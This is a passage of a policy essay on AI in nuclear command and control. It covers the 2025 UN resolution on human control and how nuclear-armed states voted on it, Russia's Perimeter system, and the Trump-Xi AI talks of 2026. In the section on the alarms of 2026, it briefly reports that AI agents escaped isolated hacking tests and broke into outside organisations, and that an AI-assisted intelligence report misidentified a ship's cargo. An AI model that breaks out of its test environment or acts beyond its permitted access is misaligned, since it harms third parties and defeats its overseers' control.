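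Mexico submitted its draft in mid-October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons and has not been joined by any nuclear-armed state. According to Michael Depp, many governments had resisted a sentence about nuclear weapons in an American declaration two years earlier because it seemed to legitimise the weapons. Mexico's group avoided that problem by adding the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" to each of its requests on human control.

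The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" of NC3 systems, including any that use AI. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming that such systems will stay under human control and will not on their own initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also asks these states to tell relevant forums how they carry out the policies. In the third, it calls on disarmament bodies to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures, and in the fourth, it puts the subject on its agenda for the following year.

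The first paragraph is broader than the Lima sentence or the American, British and French promise because it covers whole systems, including their radars, message networks and maintenance software. A state that followed it would have to supervise the software a radar uses to tell missiles from debris, even if officers checked every warning afterwards. But the Assembly did not ask anyone to remove AI from NC3, and it did not define control or oversight, so an engineer who could switch the software off might be enough.

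Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so even the word "demands" creates no legal duty. The other requests are milder. States would report on their policies "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security". The request to publish a policy is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which in NPT usage means only the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could say it did not apply to them.

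Mexico's drafters also tried to build on the nuclear powers' existing promises. The preamble quotes the Lima sentence and urges other states to make similar declarations. It then quotes the 2022 promise but attributes it only to France and Britain, although the United States was a co-author. The drafters may have thought that mentioning the United States once was enough, or doubted that the Trump administration still held to the broader promise.

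Mexico's delegate told the committee that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new process. Egypt's delegate, who voted for it, later regretted that Mexico had given up much of what it wanted to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support the resolution. His speech is in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

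The committee voted on 31 October 2025, first on two paragraphs and then on the whole text. One was the sixth paragraph of the preamble, which lists technical weaknesses of AI such as malfunction, intrusion, bias and hallucination. The other was the fourth operative paragraph, which only puts the subject on the next year's agenda. The table combines the official record in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) with accounts of the final vote in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

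| State | Technical weaknesses of AI | Agenda for 2026 | Whole text, committee | Whole text, Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
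| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | For | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |
| All states (for, against, abstained) | 94, 8, 47 | 101, 7, 43 | 115, 8, 44 | 118, 9, 44 |

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the final text and three abstained. The other votes against it came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

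Most of America's allies abstained on the whole text in the committee, including all 29 NATO members without their own nuclear weapons. One of these was the Netherlands, which, with South Korea, had started the summits on military AI that produced the Seoul sentence on human control. South Korea also abstained on the whole text, and it voted against the paragraph on technical weaknesses. Australia, which also relies on American nuclear protection, voted in favor every time.

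The allies' abstentions show that their support for human control was not enough to make them vote for this resolution. They probably also wanted to avoid embarrassing Washington, London and Paris, though an ally that fully shared the three governments' objections could have joined them in voting against it.

### The reasons they gave

In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which the French delegate read on behalf of the United States, Britain and France, the three countries gave one reason for opposing Mexico's text: it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their 2022 promise, an early sign that the Trump administration had kept the Biden administration's policy.

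Their complaint has some basis. The preamble mentions opportunities only for disarmament tasks such as verification, and leaves out the uses that interest the people who run nuclear forces, such as early warning. According to the European Leadership Network (2025), the five nuclear-weapon states are considering AI for functions that might directly or indirectly affect nuclear decisions, partly because their infrastructure is old and partly because they do not want to fall behind. A government considering such uses would not welcome an annual resolution that describes AI in NC3 almost entirely as a danger.

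Yet several governments that made the same complaint did not vote against the text. Australia wanted more balance and Switzerland wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but both voted in favour. Japan abstained because it thought risks and opportunities needed balancing. India also abstained. Its delegate said that humans would make any decision to use Indian nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. The complaint about benefits can therefore explain why a government withheld its support, but not why three governments voted against the text.

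Russia gave a fuller explanation. Its delegate called the initiative "clearly premature" because governments had not agreed on what AI or human control meant, so any commitment could be interpreted in many ways. He also thought it counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from strategic stability as a whole. He objected to the forum as well, because he wanted such sensitive matters discussed mainly among states that have nuclear weapons.

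China's reasons are harder to establish. The day before the vote, while discussing a different resolution, Japan's annual text on nuclear disarmament, its delegate objected to attempts to turn openness about nuclear forces into a uniform standard. He said each country should take such measures voluntarily and according to its own conditions. Mexico's request that nuclear powers publish their policies raises the same difficulty for Beijing, but the request is for them to do so "voluntarily", which partly meets the objection. That may help explain why China abstained rather than voting against the text.

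China may also have abstained out of habit. In the same week, it abstained on a resolution calling on the nuclear-weapon states to disarm faster, which the other four voted against. It also abstained in a vote on a meeting about help for victims of nuclear tests, which Russia, Britain and France opposed. Abstaining lets China avoid accepting obligations and keep some distance from the governments that vote no, which probably helps its standing with the many developing countries that support these texts.

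On the same day in December, the Assembly adopted a more general resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5. Klare quotes the American delegation's warning that this resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, an objection often wrongly attached to Mexico's text. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, add that the delegation called any attempt to determine the future of AI at the United Nations a gross violation of national sovereignty. The United States had supported the 2024 version of the general resolution. The remarks probably reflect the Trump administration's view of Mexico's text as well, but the reason it gave for its vote on that text was the missing benefits.

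### Content or forum

The breadth of the text does not explain how the four governments with pledges divided. China had promised only that people would decide on nuclear use, so it should have resisted most if breadth had been the main obstacle. Instead it abstained, while the other three, which had already accepted human involvement in warning, advice and transmission, voted against the text. Breadth may still have mattered, because human involvement in critical actions is a weaker commitment than human control of whole systems.

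The request for openness does not explain the split much better. Britain and France had already published a policy, so they could have claimed to have done most of what Mexico wanted. They would have had difficulty with the word "operationalizing", because it raises the question of what an officer does at each step, which none of the three governments has answered in public. But their joint statement did not mention the request, and they could have answered it with a paragraph of their choosing.

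Language about disarmament is another possible reason. Western nuclear powers often reject such language. In the same joint statement, the three governments criticised several other resolutions for how they described the effects of nuclear war or the balance of duties under the NPT, but they did not criticise Mexico's text on either ground. Its preamble opens by claiming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and all five nuclear-weapon states had accepted almost the same words in the final document of the 2010 NPT conference.

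The separate vote on the agenda paragraph is the most informative because that paragraph only ensured that the subject would come back in 2026. It contained nothing about disarmament, the scope of human control or the benefits of AI. Belgium, Canada and Japan voted for it but abstained on the whole text, as one would expect of governments that disliked the wording but wanted to keep talking. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against the paragraph, evidently because they did not want the Assembly to discuss nuclear command every year, whatever the next text said.

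The American vote also has a more mundane explanation. The American delegate asked the sponsors of all the annual nuclear resolutions to submit them only every two or three years, to avoid repeating the same contentious votes. The United States also opposed the general resolution on military AI and one on autonomous weapons that year, so it was hostile to nearly everything the Assembly proposed on these subjects.

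Britain and France neither voted against the general resolution on military AI nor abstained on it, and that resolution also led to further talks, at a meeting in Geneva. They therefore seem to object specifically to the United Nations discussing nuclear command. Russia openly took a similar position, saying that the matter should be left to nuclear-armed states.

Even that is too simple, because all three Western powers had endorsed human control in Seoul in 2024 alongside dozens of states without nuclear weapons. But the wording in Seoul was their own, and nobody there asked them to report on it or planned to revisit it each year. In New York, governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons had written the text and would probably write the next one. A nuclear power that treats human control as a description of its own policy can decide what the words mean and when it has complied, but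 once the Assembly demands human control, other governments can claim a say in both.

This fits the explanation based on control and standing better than the others, though the authority at stake is the state's as well as its leader's. The explanation that states cooperate when little is required of them also has some support, because Mexico asked for more than the earlier pledges had. But the additional requests were voluntary and the resolution was not binding, so they can explain only part of the resistance. If states were acting on fear of accidents, we would expect them to vote in favour.

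The votes do not show that the earlier promises were insincere. Three of the governments repeated theirs while explaining why they opposed the resolution, and China issued a new statement within weeks. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, quoted by the Arms Control Association, China said that people must take ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be "under human control". Taken literally, that covers more than the Lima sentence. Pakistan's position is even odder. It had told the United Nations that it supported human control over nuclear employment decisions and had urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle, yet it abstained on a resolution with a similar aim.

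RSIS nevertheless regards the resolution as a key platform for continued multilateral talks on the human role in NC3. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, is more cautious and describes the resolution as limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The platform will be of little use if the states that run NC3 systems stay away, although the majority can at least make them explain their positions each autumn.

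The subject is on the provisional agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. If sponsors follow the 2025 timetable, they will submit a new draft in mid-October and the committee will vote around the end of the month, so early October is too soon for a result. If the new draft acknowledged AI's uses in early warning and the three governments still voted against it, the Western complaint would look much less like the real reason for their opposition.

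### The treaty conference of 2026

The parties to the NPT review the treaty roughly every five years. Unlike the General Assembly, a review conference normally adopts its final document by consensus, so a single government can remove a paragraph or block the whole text. The majority with which Mexico could outvote the nuclear powers in the General Assembly in December 2025 would therefore not have been enough at the review conference a few months later.

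Negotiators dropped a paragraph on AI that had appeared in a draft of the conference's final document. Russia was reportedly the only state that opposed the paragraph, but this claim comes from a single account of closed negotiations and remains unconfirmed. Comparing successive drafts can show when the paragraph was removed, but not who asked for the removal or how many other states welcomed it.

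The claim that Russia opposed the paragraph is plausible, because its delegate had argued only six months earlier that commitments on human control were premature. The claim that nobody else opposed it is more doubtful. The United States, Britain and France had also voted against the Assembly's text, and China had abstained. In a negotiation that needs consensus, a government that dislikes a paragraph can stay silent once another has objected, and so get the result it wants without having to defend it. The four silent governments may all have supported the paragraph, or some may have supported it while others were content to let Russia take the blame.

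The reports that governments submitted for the conference give some support to the first reading. In its report, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. The 2022 version had applied to actions "critical to" those steps, so the promise survived the change of president, and the Trump administration's wording is at least as broad. France's report also referred to the 2022 promise. Both governments therefore came to the conference with wording they could accept. Whether they would have accepted the conference's paragraph depends on how far it went beyond that wording.

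If the account is right, the Western powers tolerated a paragraph on AI at the NPT conference after opposing a resolution on AI in the Assembly. That would fit the conclusion that forum and authorship affected their votes in December. Under the NPT, unlike in the Assembly, the five nuclear-weapon states have a recognised position, and the consensus rule gives each of them a veto over every word.

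The conference ended without consensus because of a dispute over Iran, which was unrelated to the loss of the AI paragraph. The paragraph would still have fallen with the rest of the document if Russia had accepted it.

### Russia's case against a common text

Russia does not reject human control as such. In comments to the United Nations on military AI, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that a person is responsible for any decision to use force. In its report to the 2026 conference, it stated that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. Both quotations are from unofficial translations on the Arms Control Association's factsheet.

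The 2026 sentence is loosely worded. "Decisive role" suggests that people make the final decision, but leaves open what happens before that. The sentence covers nuclear weapons in general and does not mention the decision to launch. Still, it is similar enough to the other pledges that Russia could have accepted a general paragraph on human control without changing its policy. The theory that states make such pledges because they require little change therefore does not easily explain Russia's opposition, unless Moscow expected a first text to lead to more demanding ones.

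Russia officially objects that nobody has defined the terms. The objection is serious because two governments that use "human control" differently could mistake an accident for an attack. Russia made the same argument in its comments to the United Nations, where it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them.

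But the argument would be more convincing if Russia were trying to define the terms. The third paragraph of Mexico's resolution called for "common understandings", which the Russian delegate said were missing. Russia would prefer to develop them among nuclear-armed states, yet the Arms Control Association finds that the main nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. If agreement must wait for definitions from states that are not discussing the subject, the objection can postpone it indefinitely.

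Russia has taken a similar line on autonomous weapons in general. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) explains why Russia voted against that year's Assembly resolution on them, which it said pursued an "unacceptable goal". Russia has long preferred to keep the subject in an expert group in Geneva that works by consensus, where it can block any result. It already preferred small or consensus-based forums before the argument about AI in NC3 began, so it would probably have resisted Mexico's text even if it had nothing particular to hide.

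Russia's relations with the West, which are poor because of the war in Ukraine, also matter. By agreeing to a Western formula, Russia would have given Washington, London and Paris a small diplomatic success for which they had offered nothing. China made such a concession at Lima, which put some distance between it and Moscow, but it got a joint statement with an American president in return. Russia would not have gained that kind of recognition from a paragraph in a long conference document.

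There may also be a military reason, because Russia is developing weapons that operate for long periods without a crew. The American delegate told the committee in November 2025 that Russia had tested two of them during that session: a nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon, an underwater vehicle built to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. A person can decide to launch Poseidon, but seawater blocks most radio signals, so it may then have to travel for days with little or no contact. A promise of human control over the launch decision would not restrict it, but a broader promise of human control over nuclear weapons might, because other governments could ask whether anyone can recall Poseidon after launch.

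### Perimeter

Writers who explain Russia's reluctance usually point to Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West. The Soviet Union built this system so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders and cut their communications. The fear of such a strike was realistic. By the early 1980s American missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten command bunkers, and Soviet officials worried that missiles launched from Europe or nearby submarines would reach Moscow within minutes.

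Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems. He talked to the American analyst Bruce Blair, who described it in *The New York Times* in 1993, and later to the journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* appeared in 2009. In their accounts, the system worked in five steps.

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on. In peacetime it lay dormant.
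2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation, shocks in the ground and changes in air pressure.
3. The system checked whether its links to the political leadership and the General Staff still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers gave the command, special rockets took off and flew across the country, sending launch orders by radio to the missiles that had survived.

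The Soviet military tested the last step in November 1984, when a command rocket successfully ordered a heavy missile to launch, and put the system on duty early in 1985. Until 1991, the United States also kept rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but people had to decide to send those orders, so command rockets alone do not make a doomsday machine.

The dispute is about the fourth and fifth steps. In the version Yarynich described, machines gathered the evidence and transferred the authority, but people made the launch decision. Other former Soviet officials gave conflicting answers when John Hines interviewed them in the early 1990s for a Pentagon-funded study. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that sensors could trigger even if no commander survived. Viktor Surikov, who had worked at a missile research institute, said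 engineers had designed such an automatic trigger but the General Staff had rejected it.

| Claim about Perimeter | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union built and tested it | Several former officials agree, and rocket tests took place | Well established |
| Sensors and link checks were automated | Yarynich and others | Strong, though from participants |
| Officers made the final decision | Yarynich, supported by Surikov's account of a rejected automatic version | Probable; Korobushin disagreed |
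| It is still on duty | Russia's missile forces commander said so in 2011, and a former chief of staff repeated it in 2018 | Probable |
| Russia has since automated the final decision | No public evidence | Conjecture |
| It now uses AI | No public evidence | Conjecture |

Yarynich's version is the most credible, because it is detailed and because Surikov's account helps explain where the rumours of a fully automatic system came from. But all these men were recalling secret work, often years later, and none could describe what Russia has changed since. When officials say the military has modernised Perimeter, they might mean new radios, new rockets or new software. The original system relied on fixed rules, so calling it an early form of AI is misleading.

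Yarynich also defended Perimeter. He argued that some automation made a mistaken launch less likely by taking pressure off the leader. A leader who receives a doubtful warning of attack must otherwise launch at once or risk losing the chance to respond. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and he died. The argument is good for the first minutes of a crisis but weaker later on, because a conventional attack on command posts could cut the communication links, and a single nuclear explosion, perhaps accidental, could be enough to trigger the sensors. The officers in the bunker would then have to decide whether to launch without being able to ask anyone what had happened.

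The phrase "human control" does not specify who must exercise control or when. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would satisfy the Lima sentence because people decide whether to launch. It is harder to reconcile with Russia's report to the 2026 conference, which supports its claim of human control by citing strict oversight by the highest leaders, because Perimeter exists for use when those leaders are dead. Russia could answer that the leaders exercise oversight when they activate the system, but a state that let a machine launch after a leader had activated it could say the same. Meeting the Assembly's request to explain how control works in practice would therefore take more than meeting the demand for control itself.

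Perimeter could explain Russia's votes if Russia has removed the officers from the system, but nobody has shown that it has. The American, British and French votes count against giving this explanation much weight, because those states opposed the same resolution and none of them is known to have such a system. Russian diplomats have not cited Perimeter as a reason, though they would be unlikely to do so even if it were one.

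A more modest link is possible, because a government that benefits from hinting at Perimeter would lose something by publishing how the system works, even if officers still make the final decision. Perimeter deters an enemy best if the enemy believes that killing the leadership will not prevent retaliation, and uncertainty about the officers' role may add to the effect. The Soviet Union kept the system secret and so gained little from it as a threat, but Russian politicians have since used its reputation. In July 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel, and Trump announced the next day that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

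## Trump and Xi in 2026

The Geneva talks of May 2024 were the last official dialogue on AI between the United States and China for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the third meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go far beyond the Lima sentence, but neither government has put it in writing.

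### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel with China on AI, like those it had on other sensitive subjects, but that its form was "yet to be determined". Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. According to Xiao, Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments.

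On 20 September Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. The Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Most of the meeting was about trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) discusses AI only in its last sentence.

The presidents met at the White House on 24 September, and War on the Rocks quotes the account each government published when the visit ended. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel. China said the two countries could continue their dialogue on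 AI, discuss its risks and benefits and jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse". It also said that "AI must be kept under human control", which the White House does not seem to have mentioned.

The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's account kept the old term. Neither side explained what would count as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted this omission in the White House fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that nobody knew what each side would have to tell the other.

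It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The word "next" suggests that the White House counted the September talks as the first one. As late as 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session. If their conversation was the exchange, the two governments kept to their timetable. But an hour-long meeting and an unplanned lunch that also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran left little time for comparing test methods.

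Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks, in which Xi called on both sides to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The next day Bessent gave CNBC a much more specific account, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

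Trump was vaguer. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and told a Fox News reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times. The newspaper asked the White House for more detail about the agreement but had received no answer by publication.

### How it compares with the Lima sentence

| | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
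|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in general | "Any military decisions that SI makes" and "major military actions" |
| What it asks for | Human control | Human control | Human involvement; no autonomy for major actions |
| Who put it on record | Both governments, in nearly the same words | China | Bessent, in a television interview |
| Follow-up | None | A dialogue and an incident channel | None announced |

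Bessent described the understanding in three ways that differ in scope. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would rule out weapons like the Phalanx, a gun that many navies use to shoot down incoming missiles. It can fire without human approval because a sailor would be too slow. The Phalanx follows fixed rules, so Bessent might not call it SI, but the same problem arises with any newer defence that has learned from data. The second description covers only "major" actions. The third, from later in the interview, was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An officer who sends out a swarm of drones would satisfy this even if the drones then chose all their own targets.

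A nuclear strike is a major military action by any definition, so all three versions cover it. But people can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for instance by approving whatever a machine recommends. The Lima sentence therefore remains the stronger promise on nuclear use, and the Shenzhen understanding applies a weaker requirement to a much wider range of military actions.

It is also much less firm, because it appears in neither government's readout. Bessent probably did not invent it, since it fits Xi's remark about human control. He may have turned a general statement by Xi, which Trump agreed with, into a specific agreement about armed forces. Xi could have agreed to the specific version without changing Chinese policy, because China's 2025 white paper on arms control had already called for human control of all relevant weapons systems.

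The Pentagon, which would have to apply the understanding on the American side, is moving towards more autonomy. Frudd reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. These plans are compatible with the understanding if "involved" means only that an officer gives the first order. Congress could set a stricter standard, but two bills on human responsibility that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June have not passed.

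### The alarms of 2026

Three developments in 2026 gave governments new reasons to worry about AI, but two of them became public some time after the White House had started looking for a channel.

| When it happened | When the public learned of it | Event | Officials who linked it to the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | By May | Anthropic's Mythos model proved exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems | Unnamed American officials, in May |
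| Spring | 18 September | An AI-assisted report wrongly placed nuclear components on a Chinese ship | None publicly, it appears |
| July | July and August | AI agents broke into outside systems during tests | None publicly, it appears |

Mythos is the most likely reason the calculation changed. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over the model in Beijing and Washington had prompted the discussions about a channel. The same article reports that Bessent was "spooked" after American bank executives described their vulnerabilities to him, and that he then recommended government reviews of new models. Four months later he proposed an incident channel to the Chinese. This links fear to cooperation more directly than anything known about Lima, where Sullivan had denied that the danger was imminent. But the fear was about banks and government databases, which have little to do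 with nuclear command and control.

China's fears are less clear. Sullivan told the newspaper in May that the Chinese leaders' "level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up", but he had been out of office for more than a year. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some doubted they would ever catch up. Remler was describing a fear of losing a race, and a government that expects to lose has good reason to ask for restraint even if it thinks accidents are unlikely.

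After the September meeting, Trump said, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," and added that he would not be "putting on brakes". By Sullivan's account, Chinese officials had seen American proposals to limit AI as a trap in 2024, and Trump was now making much the same accusation against China. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he had also dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as a "hoax", so he does not claim to have the fear that might explain why he made the agreement.

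The July break-ins are closer to the kind of event an incident channel could handle. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that studies the abilities of AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Software that escapes from a test can cross a border as easily as it can reach another company, and in early September Xiao cited the growing number of such incidents as a reason to resume official talks. But Xiao is a scholar, and the White House had wanted a channel since May, so the break-ins may have added urgency but cannot have prompted the original interest.

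### The false report about a Chinese ship

The third alarm is the only one about a military decision. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

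Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of how an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

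One of CNN's four sources said the mistake "almost started a war". That is possible but hard to judge. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not come close to war. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than a port inspection, but CNN's sources were anonymous and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment.

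The incident shows a weakness in what Bessent announced two months later. An analyst wrote the report, officers believed it, and a human commander would have given the order to board, so the military could have seized the ship without breaking any of the three versions of the understanding. A strict reading of human control might not have helped either, because the commander would have been in full control of the operation but misinformed about the cargo. The danger arose at the advice stage, which the Lima sentence also leaves out. A rule requiring analysts to mark the AI-written parts of a report would have been more useful, since the mistake came to light once somebody checked.

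An incident channel would not have helped at the crucial moment, because the Americans thought they had caught a smuggler and did not know there had been an incident. The channel could have been valuable an hour later, if the boarding party had found nothing and Washington had needed to explain itself quickly.

American officials presumably knew about the near miss for months before the September summit, while the Chinese government may have learned of it from CNN two days before the New York talks. The near miss could have influenced both sides, but no participant in the talks seems to have said so yet. The closeness of the dates proves little, because the two governments had planned the summit long before.

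### Confidence-building without limits

The political scientist Erica Lonergan argues in War on the Rocks that the September agreements should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They do not slow AI development in either country, change which of them is ahead, or include any means of verification or enforcement. She thinks they could reduce the risk of an accidental war if they make it easier for each side to find out what the other is doing.

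Lonergan argues that both governments expect AI to bring large military advantages, so neither will accept limits while the technology is changing fast and nobody knows what those advantages will be. A channel serves their shared interest in avoiding an accidental war without limiting those advantages. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that they required mutual self-interest rather than trust. Lonergan is somewhat optimistic because the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to such measures, beginning with the hotline, when they trusted each other very little.

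She also argues that these measures are unlikely to stop a state that has decided to attack, but they create expectations about normal behaviour, and a departure from that behaviour can serve as a warning. If China reported AI incidents regularly for three years and then stopped, American officials would know that something had changed.

Lonergan warns that voluntary measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed with the Vienna Document. Negotiators may also come to value the process for its own sake and lose sight of its intended security benefits. She therefore wants talks with a narrow, well-defined purpose.

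The incident channel does not yet meet that standard. One of her Cold War examples, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, set rules for captains, such as a ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side's passing ships. The two navies also met every year to review what had gone wrong. The SI channel has no published definition of an incident and no duty to report one.

Which of the alarms of 2026 the channel would cover depends on how it defines an incident. The release of a model like Mythos creates a new danger but is not an incident, and Trump has said that he does not want to "open it up" to China. A false intelligence report is an incident, but the Americans would be reluctant to admit one because doing so would reveal how they watch Chinese ships. The remaining case is software that escapes and does damage abroad, which the victim will probably notice anyway. Under the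 1971 accidents agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union also reported events that the other could see and kept quiet about their own false alarms.

Specialists disagreed beforehand about how hard it would be to reach an agreement on military AI. The Los Angeles Times called regulating its use by the two armed forces "an almost unfathomable goal", because trust is lowest and verification hardest in that area. CNAS (2026) called it the most tractable issue on the list, since both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. Both views have been partly right so far. The presidents apparently settled on wording about military AI in an afternoon, but that wording doesn't regulate anything.

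Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, and that governments should do this "homework before paying a terrible price". The missing limits matter more for a broad promise than for a narrow one. Trust may be enough to sustain restraint on the launch decision, because a state that automates it alone probably gains little. A state that alone automates drones, cyberattacks and air defence could gain a lot, and Trump evidently thinks so, since he says that "whoever wins SI wins". Trust is not enough in these areas, as in the second version of the earlier worked example, and the Shenzhen understanding has no checks.

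### Trade and publicity

A more cynical reading is that AI was a by-product of the trade negotiations. The presidents had agreed a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, and Washington tightened restrictions on advanced chips three days before they met in Shenzhen. Xi broke decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport. In *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero explains the warmth as an attempt to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". A friendly sentence about AI would have served the same purpose.

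The trade reading explains the frequency and mood of the meetings better than their content. If China had offered human control in exchange for chips, we would expect it to have received some relief on chips, but it got none. AI was also not an obvious choice for two leaders who only wanted something easy to agree on. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that it was much simpler to show results on farm goods than on AI and chip controls. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

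Publicity explains more about the November understanding. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes Trump's trip to Asia as producing "few tangible victories". His party had also just lost ground in the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent named the AI agreement among the trip's major achievements. An official who needs a result is likely to describe a vague exchange as a firm agreement, and this is easiest in a television interview because the other side does not have to approve the wording.

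Xi was also speaking to an audience when he called both countries "leading nations" in AI at the White House in September, with the "capability and responsibility" to keep it under human control. That placed China level with the United States in a technology where Trump insists China is a year or more behind. Xi repeated the line on human control in Shenzhen. The principle commits China to little as long as it remains general, and it sets Xi apart from Trump, who talks about leaving the brakes off.

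### The Treasury's part

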